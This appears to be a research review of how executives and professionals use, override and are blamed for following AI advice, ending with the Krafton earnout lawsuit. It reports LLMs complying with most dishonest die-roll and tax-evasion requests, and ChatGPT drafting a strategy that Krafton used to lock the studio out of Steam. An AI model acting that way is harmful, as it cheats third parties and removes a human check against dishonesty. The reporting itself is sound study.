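The bankers made their recommendations for a study, but in everyday work, professionals often overrule the systems their employers give them. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that doctors, judges and supply chain workers frequently discount AI advice. They also cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

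Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to software that recommended clearance sale prices. Managers often set a different price. The company tried to change this by adding a revenue measure to their screens, and later a point of comparison for interpreting it. Managers followed the recommendations more once they had the comparison.

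This suggests that managers resisted the software partly because they couldn't tell how well it was doing by a standard they cared about. A manager who fears ending the season with a stockroom full of coats may cut prices sooner than software designed to maximise revenue would. He may judge the software's accuracy correctly and still override it because he has a different goal.

Overrides aren't always mistakes. If a store manager knows that roadworks will close the street next week, he should ignore a price based on normal trade. To find out whether overrides help, a company has to compare what happened after them with what would probably have happened otherwise. It can do this for the prices of thousands of coats, but it would be much harder for a chief executive's decision to ignore an LLM's advice on a merger.

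Pricing software also recommends a price for every item, whether or not the manager wants one. Executives choose when to consult an LLM, presumably more often when they feel unsure. So managers might often overrule the pricing software but accept most of a chatbot's advice, even though their general attitude to machines is the same.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an LLM's advice makes businesses more successful. In a five-month experiment, the researchers randomly divided 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs into two groups. One group could ask an assistant built on GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp, and the other received a standard business guide.

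On average, the assistant made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did 15% to 20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. In an early version, the researchers suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with much harder problems.

Another possibility is that stronger entrepreneurs were better at choosing which suggestions to use. A struggling shopkeeper can easily get ten ideas from an LLM, and acting on the wrong one could use up the little money she has. The researchers measured the effect of having access to the assistant, not how much weight people gave its advice. A weak business could have suffered because its owner closely followed bad advice or because she carried out good advice poorly.

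Successful executives may not benefit as the stronger entrepreneurs did. Executives of large companies also ask about hard, open-ended problems, which may be where the weaker entrepreneurs went wrong. They have the staff and money to carry out suggestions, good or bad, on a much larger scale than the entrepreneurs could.

### Real decisions by senior executives

None of this evidence comes from watching senior executives make real decisions with and without an LLM's advice. The executives in the surveys described their own attitudes, the bank tested its customers, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs ran small firms. Zara's managers made real decisions, but with pricing software. So we can't say how much weight senior executives give an LLM when their own company's money is at stake, or whether Charter's 32.8% act differently from the rest.

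Major decisions are difficult to study this way. A chief executive may make only a handful of acquisitions in her career, each unlike the others, and nobody can see how one would have turned out if she hadn't asked an LLM. Few boards would agree to have her consult an LLM on a randomly chosen half of her acquisitions. Companies may also have run comparisons they don't want to publish, since the results could embarrass executives or help plaintiffs in a lawsuit.

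Routine decisions are more promising for field studies. A retailer whose 60 regional directors each place a large order every month has 720 orders a year to study. If it showed the directors an LLM's forecast for half of those orders, chosen at random, it could learn within a year whether the forecasts led to better orders, with the company's own money at stake.

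## Experiments on blame, accountability and checks

Suppose customers buy only 90,000 of the 112,000 sets, and the board asks the sales director why she ordered so many. She can truthfully reply that the LLM recommended 140,000. Researchers have tested whether answers like that reduce blame, and whether people weigh advice better when they know they will have to explain themselves. They haven't yet tested this with real boards, and the participants who assigned blame were mostly students, online workers and adults imagining themselves on a jury.

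### Handing over an unfair decision

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by how much money a player took from others as punishment. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, keeping 9, giving a partner 9 and leaving the other two with 1 each. He could also let his partner choose, and the partner gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest.

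Players who made the unfair choice themselves were punished by an average of 4.27 points. When players delegated and their partner made the unfair choice, they lost an average of 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Many players seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't.

An LLM cannot lose points, so a second version of the game is more relevant. In that version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, the player received 2.98 points of punishment, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore removed about one-third of the punishment, while delegating to a person removed about two-thirds. The sales director would probably get less protection than the die gave, because she kept the final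 decision and the players who used the die gave it up.

People can take blame for others even when they have no real power. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports a version of a delegation experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People who delegated the choice still received less punishment than those who chose directly, and the intermediary received more punishment than when the choice was not delegated. A junior planner whose boss lets him choose only between two bad AI forecasts could be blamed in a similar way.

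Intermediaries don't always deflect blame, though. *Shifting blame?*, by Garofalo and Rott, describes an experiment in which the decision-maker always made the choice but sometimes had a spokesperson announce it. When blame could be shifted, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. An executive who has someone else announce redundancies could make employees angrier with both of them.

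### Giving a machine a vague goal

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls. The first study had 597 people, some of whom reported their own rolls while others had a machine report for them.

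| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose the examples that trained the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the dishonest act. In the experiment, someone who turned a dial towards profit never had to write "report a six when I roll a two". An executive who tells an AI agent to hit the quarterly revenue target also leaves the method open. The stakes were a few cents, so the specific percentages won't carry over to companies.

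In a later study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for LLMs and for other people. They were not significantly more likely to ask LLMs to cheat on die rolls than to ask humans, but the LLMs complied much more often. The LLMs carried out about 95% of fully dishonest requests about die rolls, and about 60% in a similar experiment on tax evasion. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

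The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and current models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but someone has to think to add it. A finance manager who asks an analyst to skew a forecast risks an awkward conversation. If an LLM does the work without objecting, the company loses that check.

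### Judging people who followed advice

The sales director received advice and made the decision herself. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested that arrangement by having evaluators punish real people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. Evaluators were more lenient if the advice had encouraged selfishness and harsher if it had encouraged generosity. They gave human advisors slightly more of the responsibility than AI advisors (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7 when people followed selfish advice), but whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no difference to the punishment.

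If boards react the same way, the content of the advice will matter more than the fact that it came from an LLM. The LLM's recommendation of 140,000 sets might help the director a little. If it had recommended 90,000 and she had ordered 112,000 anyway, the chat log would probably hurt her.

Evaluators may also dislike overrides that turn out well. A press release on ResponseSource describes a laboratory experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam in which managers set bonuses for people who had either accepted or overridden an AI's recommendation. Managers gave smaller bonuses to people who had overridden the recommendation, even when the override led to a better outcome. The release doesn't include the amounts, so the penalty could have been small.

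Experiments on medical malpractice show the size of the effect more clearly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed responses from 1,356 US adults. Each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

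*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of the experiment with 1,202 US adults. The table arranges the US ratings from both studies by the dose the doctor gave.

| Dose given | Followed AI, 2020 | Overrode AI, 2020 | Followed AI, 2023 | Overrode AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
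| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Within each row, the doctor gave the same dose and caused the same harm. In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In 2023, the AI's support raised it by 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29. The AI's support protected the doctor about two-thirds less in 2023, perhaps because people had become more familiar with AI's mistakes, although the two samples may have differed in other ways.

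A doctor deciding whether to follow the AI faces a different comparison, because overriding it also changes the dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, following it scored 5.77 in 2020 and overriding it scored 3.87. When it recommended the unusual dose, the gap was much smaller, and in 2023 it could have been due to chance. The pressure to follow the AI is therefore strongest when its advice is conventional. Tobia and colleagues describe this as a legal incentive to accept standard advice.

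Executives could face the same incentive. Suppose an LLM recommends a conventional restructuring plan with a 20% chance of failure, and a chief executive has a less conventional plan with a 15% chance. If her plan fails, there is a 60% chance that the board will dismiss her. If the LLM's plan fails, the chance is 30%, because she can point to the advice. Her overall risk of dismissal is then 9% with her own plan and 6% with the LLM's, so she is safer with the LLM's plan even though hers would be better for the company. She may want the advice because it protects her, even if she learns nothing from it.

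The experiments can't show how often this happens. Participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching verdicts, heard no competing experts and didn't deliberate with other jurors. But the incentive doesn't seem to depend on lay jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians' ratings averaged 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it.

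In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents said they were concerned about their legal exposure when they overrode the AI. A study of mock jurors by Bernstein and colleagues gives some support to that concern. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed a finding that the AI had caught. When both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A board that knew the error rate of an LLM's forecasts might likewise judge a director less harshly for rejecting a forecast, or for making the same mistake as the LLM.

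### The moral crumple zone

Advice can protect the person who takes it from blame, but working with an automated system can also expose someone to more of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had little control over an automated system, which protected the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

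One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments disagreed. They made serious mistakes, but because of the automation they also had little practice flying by hand in such conditions. Elish argues from case histories, so we can't use her work to estimate how often people are blamed for systems they barely control.

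The shield and the crumple zone can exist in the same company. Suppose an executive buys an LLM system to summarise contracts and requires an analyst to approve 200 summaries a day. The analyst misses an error because he has about two minutes for each summary. The executive can say that a human approved every summary, but the analyst can hardly say he was only following advice, because his job was to check it. Oexl's findings on powerless intermediaries suggest that the analyst could get much of the blame.

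It isn't clear that the AI's maker would receive more of the blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations, and an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible responses. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. Doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about who would be liable for a flawed AI recommendation. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault.

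Managers may feel less responsible than others think they are. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources up to 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors. They said the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The label made no significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample.

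The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisation chart. When the drafter was labelled a tool, these managers took 51% of the accountability themselves. When it was labelled an AI employee, they took about 9 percentage points less and gave the AI about 8 points more. Their score for finding errors also fell, from 0.44 to about 0.37 out of 1. Calling the drafter a human employee had no comparable effect on the score.

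Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported the findings under a headline that also calls human workers "sloppier and lazier". The headline goes too far, because the effect appeared only in a subgroup. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people, split between three labels. If the effect is real, it is dangerous, because a manager who feels partly relieved of responsibility checks less carefully, but nobody can discipline ALEX-3, so people still bear the consequences of a missed error.

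### Whether accountability improves judgment

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments. Accountability made people think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned about it before forming an opinion and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their decisions.

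People who knew the audience's views tended to adopt them. Those who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they had done. The sales director may therefore think better if the board tells her in advance that it will ask how she weighed the forecasts. If the board asks only after the sets fail to sell, she will probably defend her decision, and an LLM can help her write that defence in a few minutes. If she knows that the chief executive is enthusiastic about AI, she may follow the LLM because that is the easiest choice to justify to him.

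More careful thought doesn't always improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to useful information but also to irrelevant information, and an LLM can easily produce a page of both.

Accountability has reduced automation bias in at least one experiment. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants worked on simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid hadn't flagged and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. However, participants could check the aid against other instruments, while executives often have no independent way to check whether a market forecast is right.

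Being accountable for using AI can have a very different effect from being accountable for accuracy. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. A human resources (HR) specialist would evaluate the workers, and the best could return for double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

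Workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when the evaluator could see their reliance on it, compared with 30.5% when it was hidden. Their accuracy was also lower when their reliance was visible, at 76.4% rather than 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but were no better at choosing when to accept the advice. Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge them on how accurate they were likely to be in another round of the same AI-assisted task. The effect persisted even when Almog assured the evaluator that the workers had a good record and told the workers about this assurance.

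The workers mainly feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment, and they had reason to. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate other workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. They did so even though their own pay depended on the future accuracy of the workers they rated highly. Executives may feel this pressure more strongly, since companies hire them largely for their judgment.

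*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for such behaviour. In its model, skilled workers sometimes know better than an algorithm and rightly override it, while less skilled workers should always follow it. Overriding the algorithm therefore looks skilled, which tempts less skilled workers to do it too.

Managers in Kremer and colleagues' study punished people for overriding AI, whereas evaluators in Almog's study punished people for following it. The results may have differed because the managers judged a choice to accept or reject a particular recommendation, so an override could look reckless. Almog's evaluators saw how often a person had given up their own answer over a whole session, which could look like weakness. If so, an executive has reason to follow the LLM on a decision the board will examine closely, and to hide how often she consults it.

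### When people and AI do worse together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether humans and AI perform better together than either does alone. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone.

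Combining humans with AI produced better results than humans alone when the humans outperformed the AI, but usually worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain, though from far fewer experiments.

The better of the two is a demanding standard, because a company may not know in advance which will do better. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used LLMs. But *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with GPT-4 and 50 physicians. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources.

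Real bail decisions show a similar problem with overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. For frequent decisions such as store orders, a company could record its managers' overrides and the outcomes to find out which managers should stay free to override.

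As AI improves, it will more often outperform the people it advises. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, requiring a manager to adjust every forecast would then do more harm. A good check has to catch bad advice without making people reject too much good advice.

### Checks that researchers have tested

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to ask for its answer, and some had to wait for it. These groups followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who immediately saw the AI's answer and an explanation.

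They still followed some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. Busy executives might switch off a feature that makes them wait, possibly starting with those who need it most.

Making an estimate first can also make the final forecast less accurate, because people tend to cling to their own figure. If the LLM is a much better forecaster than the director, she would do better to copy its figure than to write down her own and then move only 30% of the way towards the LLM's. Recording her estimate is still useful, because the company can later work out how much weight each forecast should have had, but she shouldn't feel obliged to defend it.

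Forming a view first may also protect an executive from blame. Penn State describes a March 2026 study by researchers there, at Brown University and at Seton Hall's law school. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who misjudged a brain scan and a patient who suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after an AI alert, nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it once independently and again after the AI's feedback, 53% thought so, although the diagnosis was equally wrong. A company could therefore adopt this routine to avoid blame without ever finding out whether it prevents mistakes.

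*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested another option, paying people to make independent decisions. In its experiment with 180 participants, the rewards significantly reduced overreliance on AI. The paper argues that even perfectly rational people will rely on AI too much if the incentives are wrong, and that training or better explanations won't fix this. But a fixed reward could encourage people to ignore good advice, so a company would have to set it carefully.

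An AI can also flag an important decision without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games the AI showed players the best move at critical moments, in others it only flagged those moments, and in the rest it gave no help. Players performed better with either kind of help than with none.

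Revealing the move helped players more on that move, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who received only a warning slowed down, thought harder and played better afterwards. For experts, warnings provided over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while weaker players gained less from them. Using warnings as a check therefore takes more time and gives up some of the benefit of good advice, especially for novices.

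The director could ask an LLM to mark the three weakest assumptions in her forecast without giving its own figure. She would do more of the thinking, and the figure of 140,000 wouldn't influence her. However, chess programs are extremely good at spotting critical moments, whereas an LLM may overlook the retailer that is about to drop her range. If she checks only the assumptions it marks, she shows the same automation bias as people who notice only the problems an aid flags.

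The evidence for discussion with colleagues is weaker, because the Nvidia experiment that supported it tested forecasts of only one share. Discussion also takes several people's time, and a group may talk its one well-informed member out of a good forecast.

Managers can easily overuse requests for another review. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the managers in the comparison group requested one when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request cost them money. Among managers at companies with AI on the organisation chart, the AI employee label raised the share requesting a review under this penalty from 50% to about 72%, while their own checking got worse. They may have expected the next reviewer to find what they had missed. The experiment measured how often managers asked for a review, so it can't show how many errors a second reviewer would have caught.

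### Checks that remain proposals

A company could ask a second LLM to criticise the first one's advice. Walsh reports that the researchers who watched consultants fail to change GPT-4's position recommend such "judge agents", but their study didn't test them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) tested critic models on computer code. The models found many real errors but also reported some that didn't exist. Code is easier to check than a strategy because a programmer can run it.

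A critic for business advice would need to catch bad answers without objecting to too many good ones. Suppose an LLM gives good advice on 80 questions out of 100, and a critic objects to 15 of the 20 bad answers and 16 of the 80 good ones. An executive who drops every answer the critic objects to would discard 16 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones. She would have to investigate each objection instead, which takes time. A critic trained on similar data may also miss the same errors as the first model.

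One proposal based on the bonus experiment is to encourage employees to deviate from AI recommendations they disagree with. That would reduce the pressure to follow bad advice, but it could also lead to much worse decisions, as with the bail judges, if most people's overrides are no better than chance. The proposal makes most sense where employees have information the AI lacks, such as news of a planned strike at a supplier.

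A trial in the AEA RCT Registry should provide evidence on people with leadership responsibility. The recruitment target is at least 200 participants, who will work through three short management cases. One group answers each case alone, then sees AI advice and can revise. The other group works on the first two cases without AI and uses this procedure only for the third. The comparison can show whether practice with the procedure changes how leaders use advice, but not whether answering first is better than seeing the advice immediately, because both groups answer first.

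Wiles and colleagues suggest that companies pair each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and set review standards so that managers don't pass documents on without checking them. A board would then know whom to question. But the person would also need enough time to check the work and the authority to stop it, because otherwise the arrangement would only determine who takes the blame.

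## Documented cases in courts and public bodies

In June 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean game publisher Krafton, asked ChatGPT about avoiding a payment that could reach $250 million. The dispute that followed went to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where a judge decides business cases without a jury. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) described in detail how Kim used the chatbot in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*. Unlike the experiments, the case provides evidence from a senior executive making a real decision with his own company's money.

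### A payment Krafton regretted

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game Subnautica, in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million over the studio's best four consecutive quarters. The payment would reach its maximum at revenue of about $150 million.

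Between those two figures, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton more than it brought in, so Krafton could gain by delaying a popular game until the earnout period ended. To protect the sellers against this, the contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its head, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates, for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as an intentional act of dishonesty.

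The studio planned to release an early version of Subnautica 2 in August 2025. In May, Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case, about twice the $93.5 million at which Krafton valued the studio. Kim, who had led the acquisition, told Cleveland that he would have to be accountable for the damage to the studio's book value, and he feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". At a review that month, some Krafton executives argued that the game wasn't ready. A colleague wrote that he was starting to think people wanted excuses not to pay.

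By the end of May, Kim had brought in the legal department and Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. On 2 June, Park warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the three leaders for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and harm to its reputation. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message Will quotes came from Park.

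### What ChatGPT suggested

Kim then consulted ChatGPT and told Park that it was starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained that, if so, this was "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". He asked her to contact the legal department and to call him.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up an internal task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, ChatGPT wrote a "response strategy", which he passed to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month.

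| ChatGPT's advice | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep saying that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message to fans on 12 June, which falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam, an online game store | Took control of the studio's access to Steam, so that it couldn't release the game |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands on 10 June and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

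ChatGPT also recommended bonuses to keep important staff and a mix of pressure and incentives to encourage a compromise. The two sides discussed a buyout, but the talks stalled. On 27 June, Yoon wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

Krafton dismissed Cleveland, McGuire and Gill on 1 July. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. It replaced Gill with a part-time chief executive who had never played one of the studio's games.

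### The ruling and the settlement

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July. By the November trial, Krafton had dropped its argument about the game's readiness. It now said that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

Will rejected both explanations. Krafton had known about and accepted the founders' smaller roles, and its finance staff had processed their pay cut from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The downloads were wrong, but the three leaders had made them to protect the studio's work during a takeover, and they returned the files. Neither was an intentional act of dishonesty, so Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing the leaders and seizing control of the studio.

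On 16 March 2026, Will reinstated Gill with authority over the game's release and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She extended the earnout period to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been out of his job. She did not reinstate the founders, because they had already stepped back from running the studio. She left damages for a second phase of the case.

That phase never took place. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reports that the studio released the early version in May and that it sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the payout. On 1 July, Krafton announced that the two sides had settled. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reports that they did not disclose the amount. Gill, who left again as part of the settlement, said the development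 team would receive significantly more than the original deal had promised, which would mean that trying to avoid the earnout cost Krafton more than paying it would have.

### Did ChatGPT outweigh the lawyers?

According to Fortune (2026), Kim opened ChatGPT instead of calling his lawyers when he wanted a way out of the deal. A 404 Media headline likewise describes him as ignoring his lawyers. Several facts support this reading. Kim consulted ChatGPT after Park had warned him, his company carried out most of ChatGPT's plan, and he suggested having ChatGPT draft the message to fans. He also acknowledged making dozens of queries a day about Krafton's business. GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"* reports a lawyer's claim at trial that Krafton executives had said Kim should return to Korea and "start working with humans".

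PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2* quotes Kim's testimony that he consulted the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams as well as ChatGPT, which he used to get faster answers, "just like Google search". When ChatGPT discouraged him, he asked Park to contact the legal department, which later drafted the letter to the founders.

The opinion doesn't show that Kim gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than his lawyers', because it doesn't describe a question on which the two disagreed and he sided with ChatGPT. Park and ChatGPT gave him similar answers about whether Krafton could escape the earnout, and we don't know what the lawyers advised.

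Another reading is that Kim kept asking until he got advice that suited an aim he already had. The former leaders' lawyers took a similar view of his motives. Video Games Chronicle's *Fired Subnautica 2 leads allege that Krafton CEO asked ChatGPT* quotes their claim that Krafton needed a way to "cancel the earn-out" after seeing its own forecast. Kim was complaining about the contract and considering dismissals before he turned to ChatGPT. When both Park and ChatGPT told him the earnout would be hard to avoid, he looked for another approach. His remark that ChatGPT was "starting" to say so may mean that its earlier answers had been more encouraging, but a single, possibly translated verb is weak evidence. A sycophantic model would make this kind of persistence more likely to succeed.

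However, Kim seems to have accepted the discouraging answer in part. ChatGPT answered his next known question, which was what to do if the sellers wouldn't agree to a deal rather than whether Krafton could cancel the earnout. A chief executive who believed the contract was binding might reasonably try to negotiate and prepare for the talks to fail.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's answer changed what Krafton did. Yoon had circulated a draft announcement to fans on 4 June, perhaps before ChatGPT wrote its strategy. The part of the strategy that Will quotes doesn't recommend dismissing anyone, and it was Yoon who suggested giving up on the talks. Krafton's seizure of the Steam account follows the advice more closely. Kim might have got a similar plan from his own staff, but one of them might have objected to writing it. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, people refused dishonest requests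 far more often than LLMs did.

The second reading fits the evidence better, mainly because Kim's aim came first and we don't know what his lawyers told him. But one case can't settle the matter. We can't observe what Kim would have done without ChatGPT, and he deleted the most relevant chats, so we can't check how often he asked or how he phrased his questions. Both readings could be partly true. He may have discounted anyone who told him the earnout was unavoidable and relied heavily on anything that offered him a plan.

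### Who answered for the plan

Krafton never tried to blame ChatGPT. PC Gamer reported that the company denied Kim had asked the chatbot for help avoiding the earnout, and that court transcripts showed the next day that he had consulted it. So the court didn't decide whether "the AI recommended it" would work as a defence. But Will held Krafton to its contract without considering whether ChatGPT's advice had been reasonable, and her orders applied to Krafton.

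Neither Kim nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a defendant. Krafton bore the legal consequences of a plan that Kim had pursued partly to protect his own reputation. Whether shareholders can hold a leader personally liable for such a decision depends on the law of directors' duties. Kim's fear of having to answer for an expensive acquisition may have made matters worse by giving him a reason to defend it, as Lerner and Tetlock's review would lead one to expect.

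The chats were also evidence of what Kim wanted. Dhanawade and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, say Will used ChatGPT's recommendations to infer Krafton's intent. But Krafton lost mainly because it couldn't prove that the three leaders had been intentionally dishonest, which didn't depend on Kim's motives. His motives mattered more to Krafton's claim that it would have dismissed them for the downloads alone. Will didn't believe this, because the evidence showed that Krafton had been trying to avoid the earnout.

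The chats might have mattered more in the second phase, where one remaining question was whether Krafton had acted with the primary purpose of depriving the sellers of the earnout. A chief executive's questions to a chatbot could be strong evidence of purpose.

Most of what the court learned about the two central chats came from Kim's messages to colleagues. He had deleted both chats, one about cancelling the earnout and one about having no deal, although others from around the same time survived. Krafton told the court it had not located the search histories. But Kim had told Park about the first answer on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and had shared the later strategy with Yoon. If he had discussed the same ideas aloud with one trusted colleague, the court might have had to rely on their memories alone.

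### Whether chats with an AI stay private

Kim testified that he deleted the chats because he had learned that OpenAI could use confidential company information to train its models. This is a reasonable concern, but in the United States, people who expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence. Park had mentioned possible litigation to Kim at about the time he was using ChatGPT. Will noted the deletion but did not rule on whether to penalize Krafton for it. Dhanawade and colleagues thought it might matter in the second phase and warn that deleting chats can worsen a company's position. An executive worried about training could use an account that excludes it, or save a copy of the chats in the company's records before deleting them.

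A company may also be able to keep a surviving chat out of court if it is privileged. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Will didn't rule on whether either protection applied to Kim's chats.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. According to HSF Kramer (2026), FBI agents searching Bradley Heppner's home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, which he had created after receiving a grand jury subpoena. Neither Rakoff nor the parties knew of an earlier case on the question. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives two main reasons for the decision. Heppner's exchanges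 with the consumer version of Claude weren't confidential, so attorney-client privilege didn't apply, and no lawyer had directed him to have them, so they weren't protected as work product.

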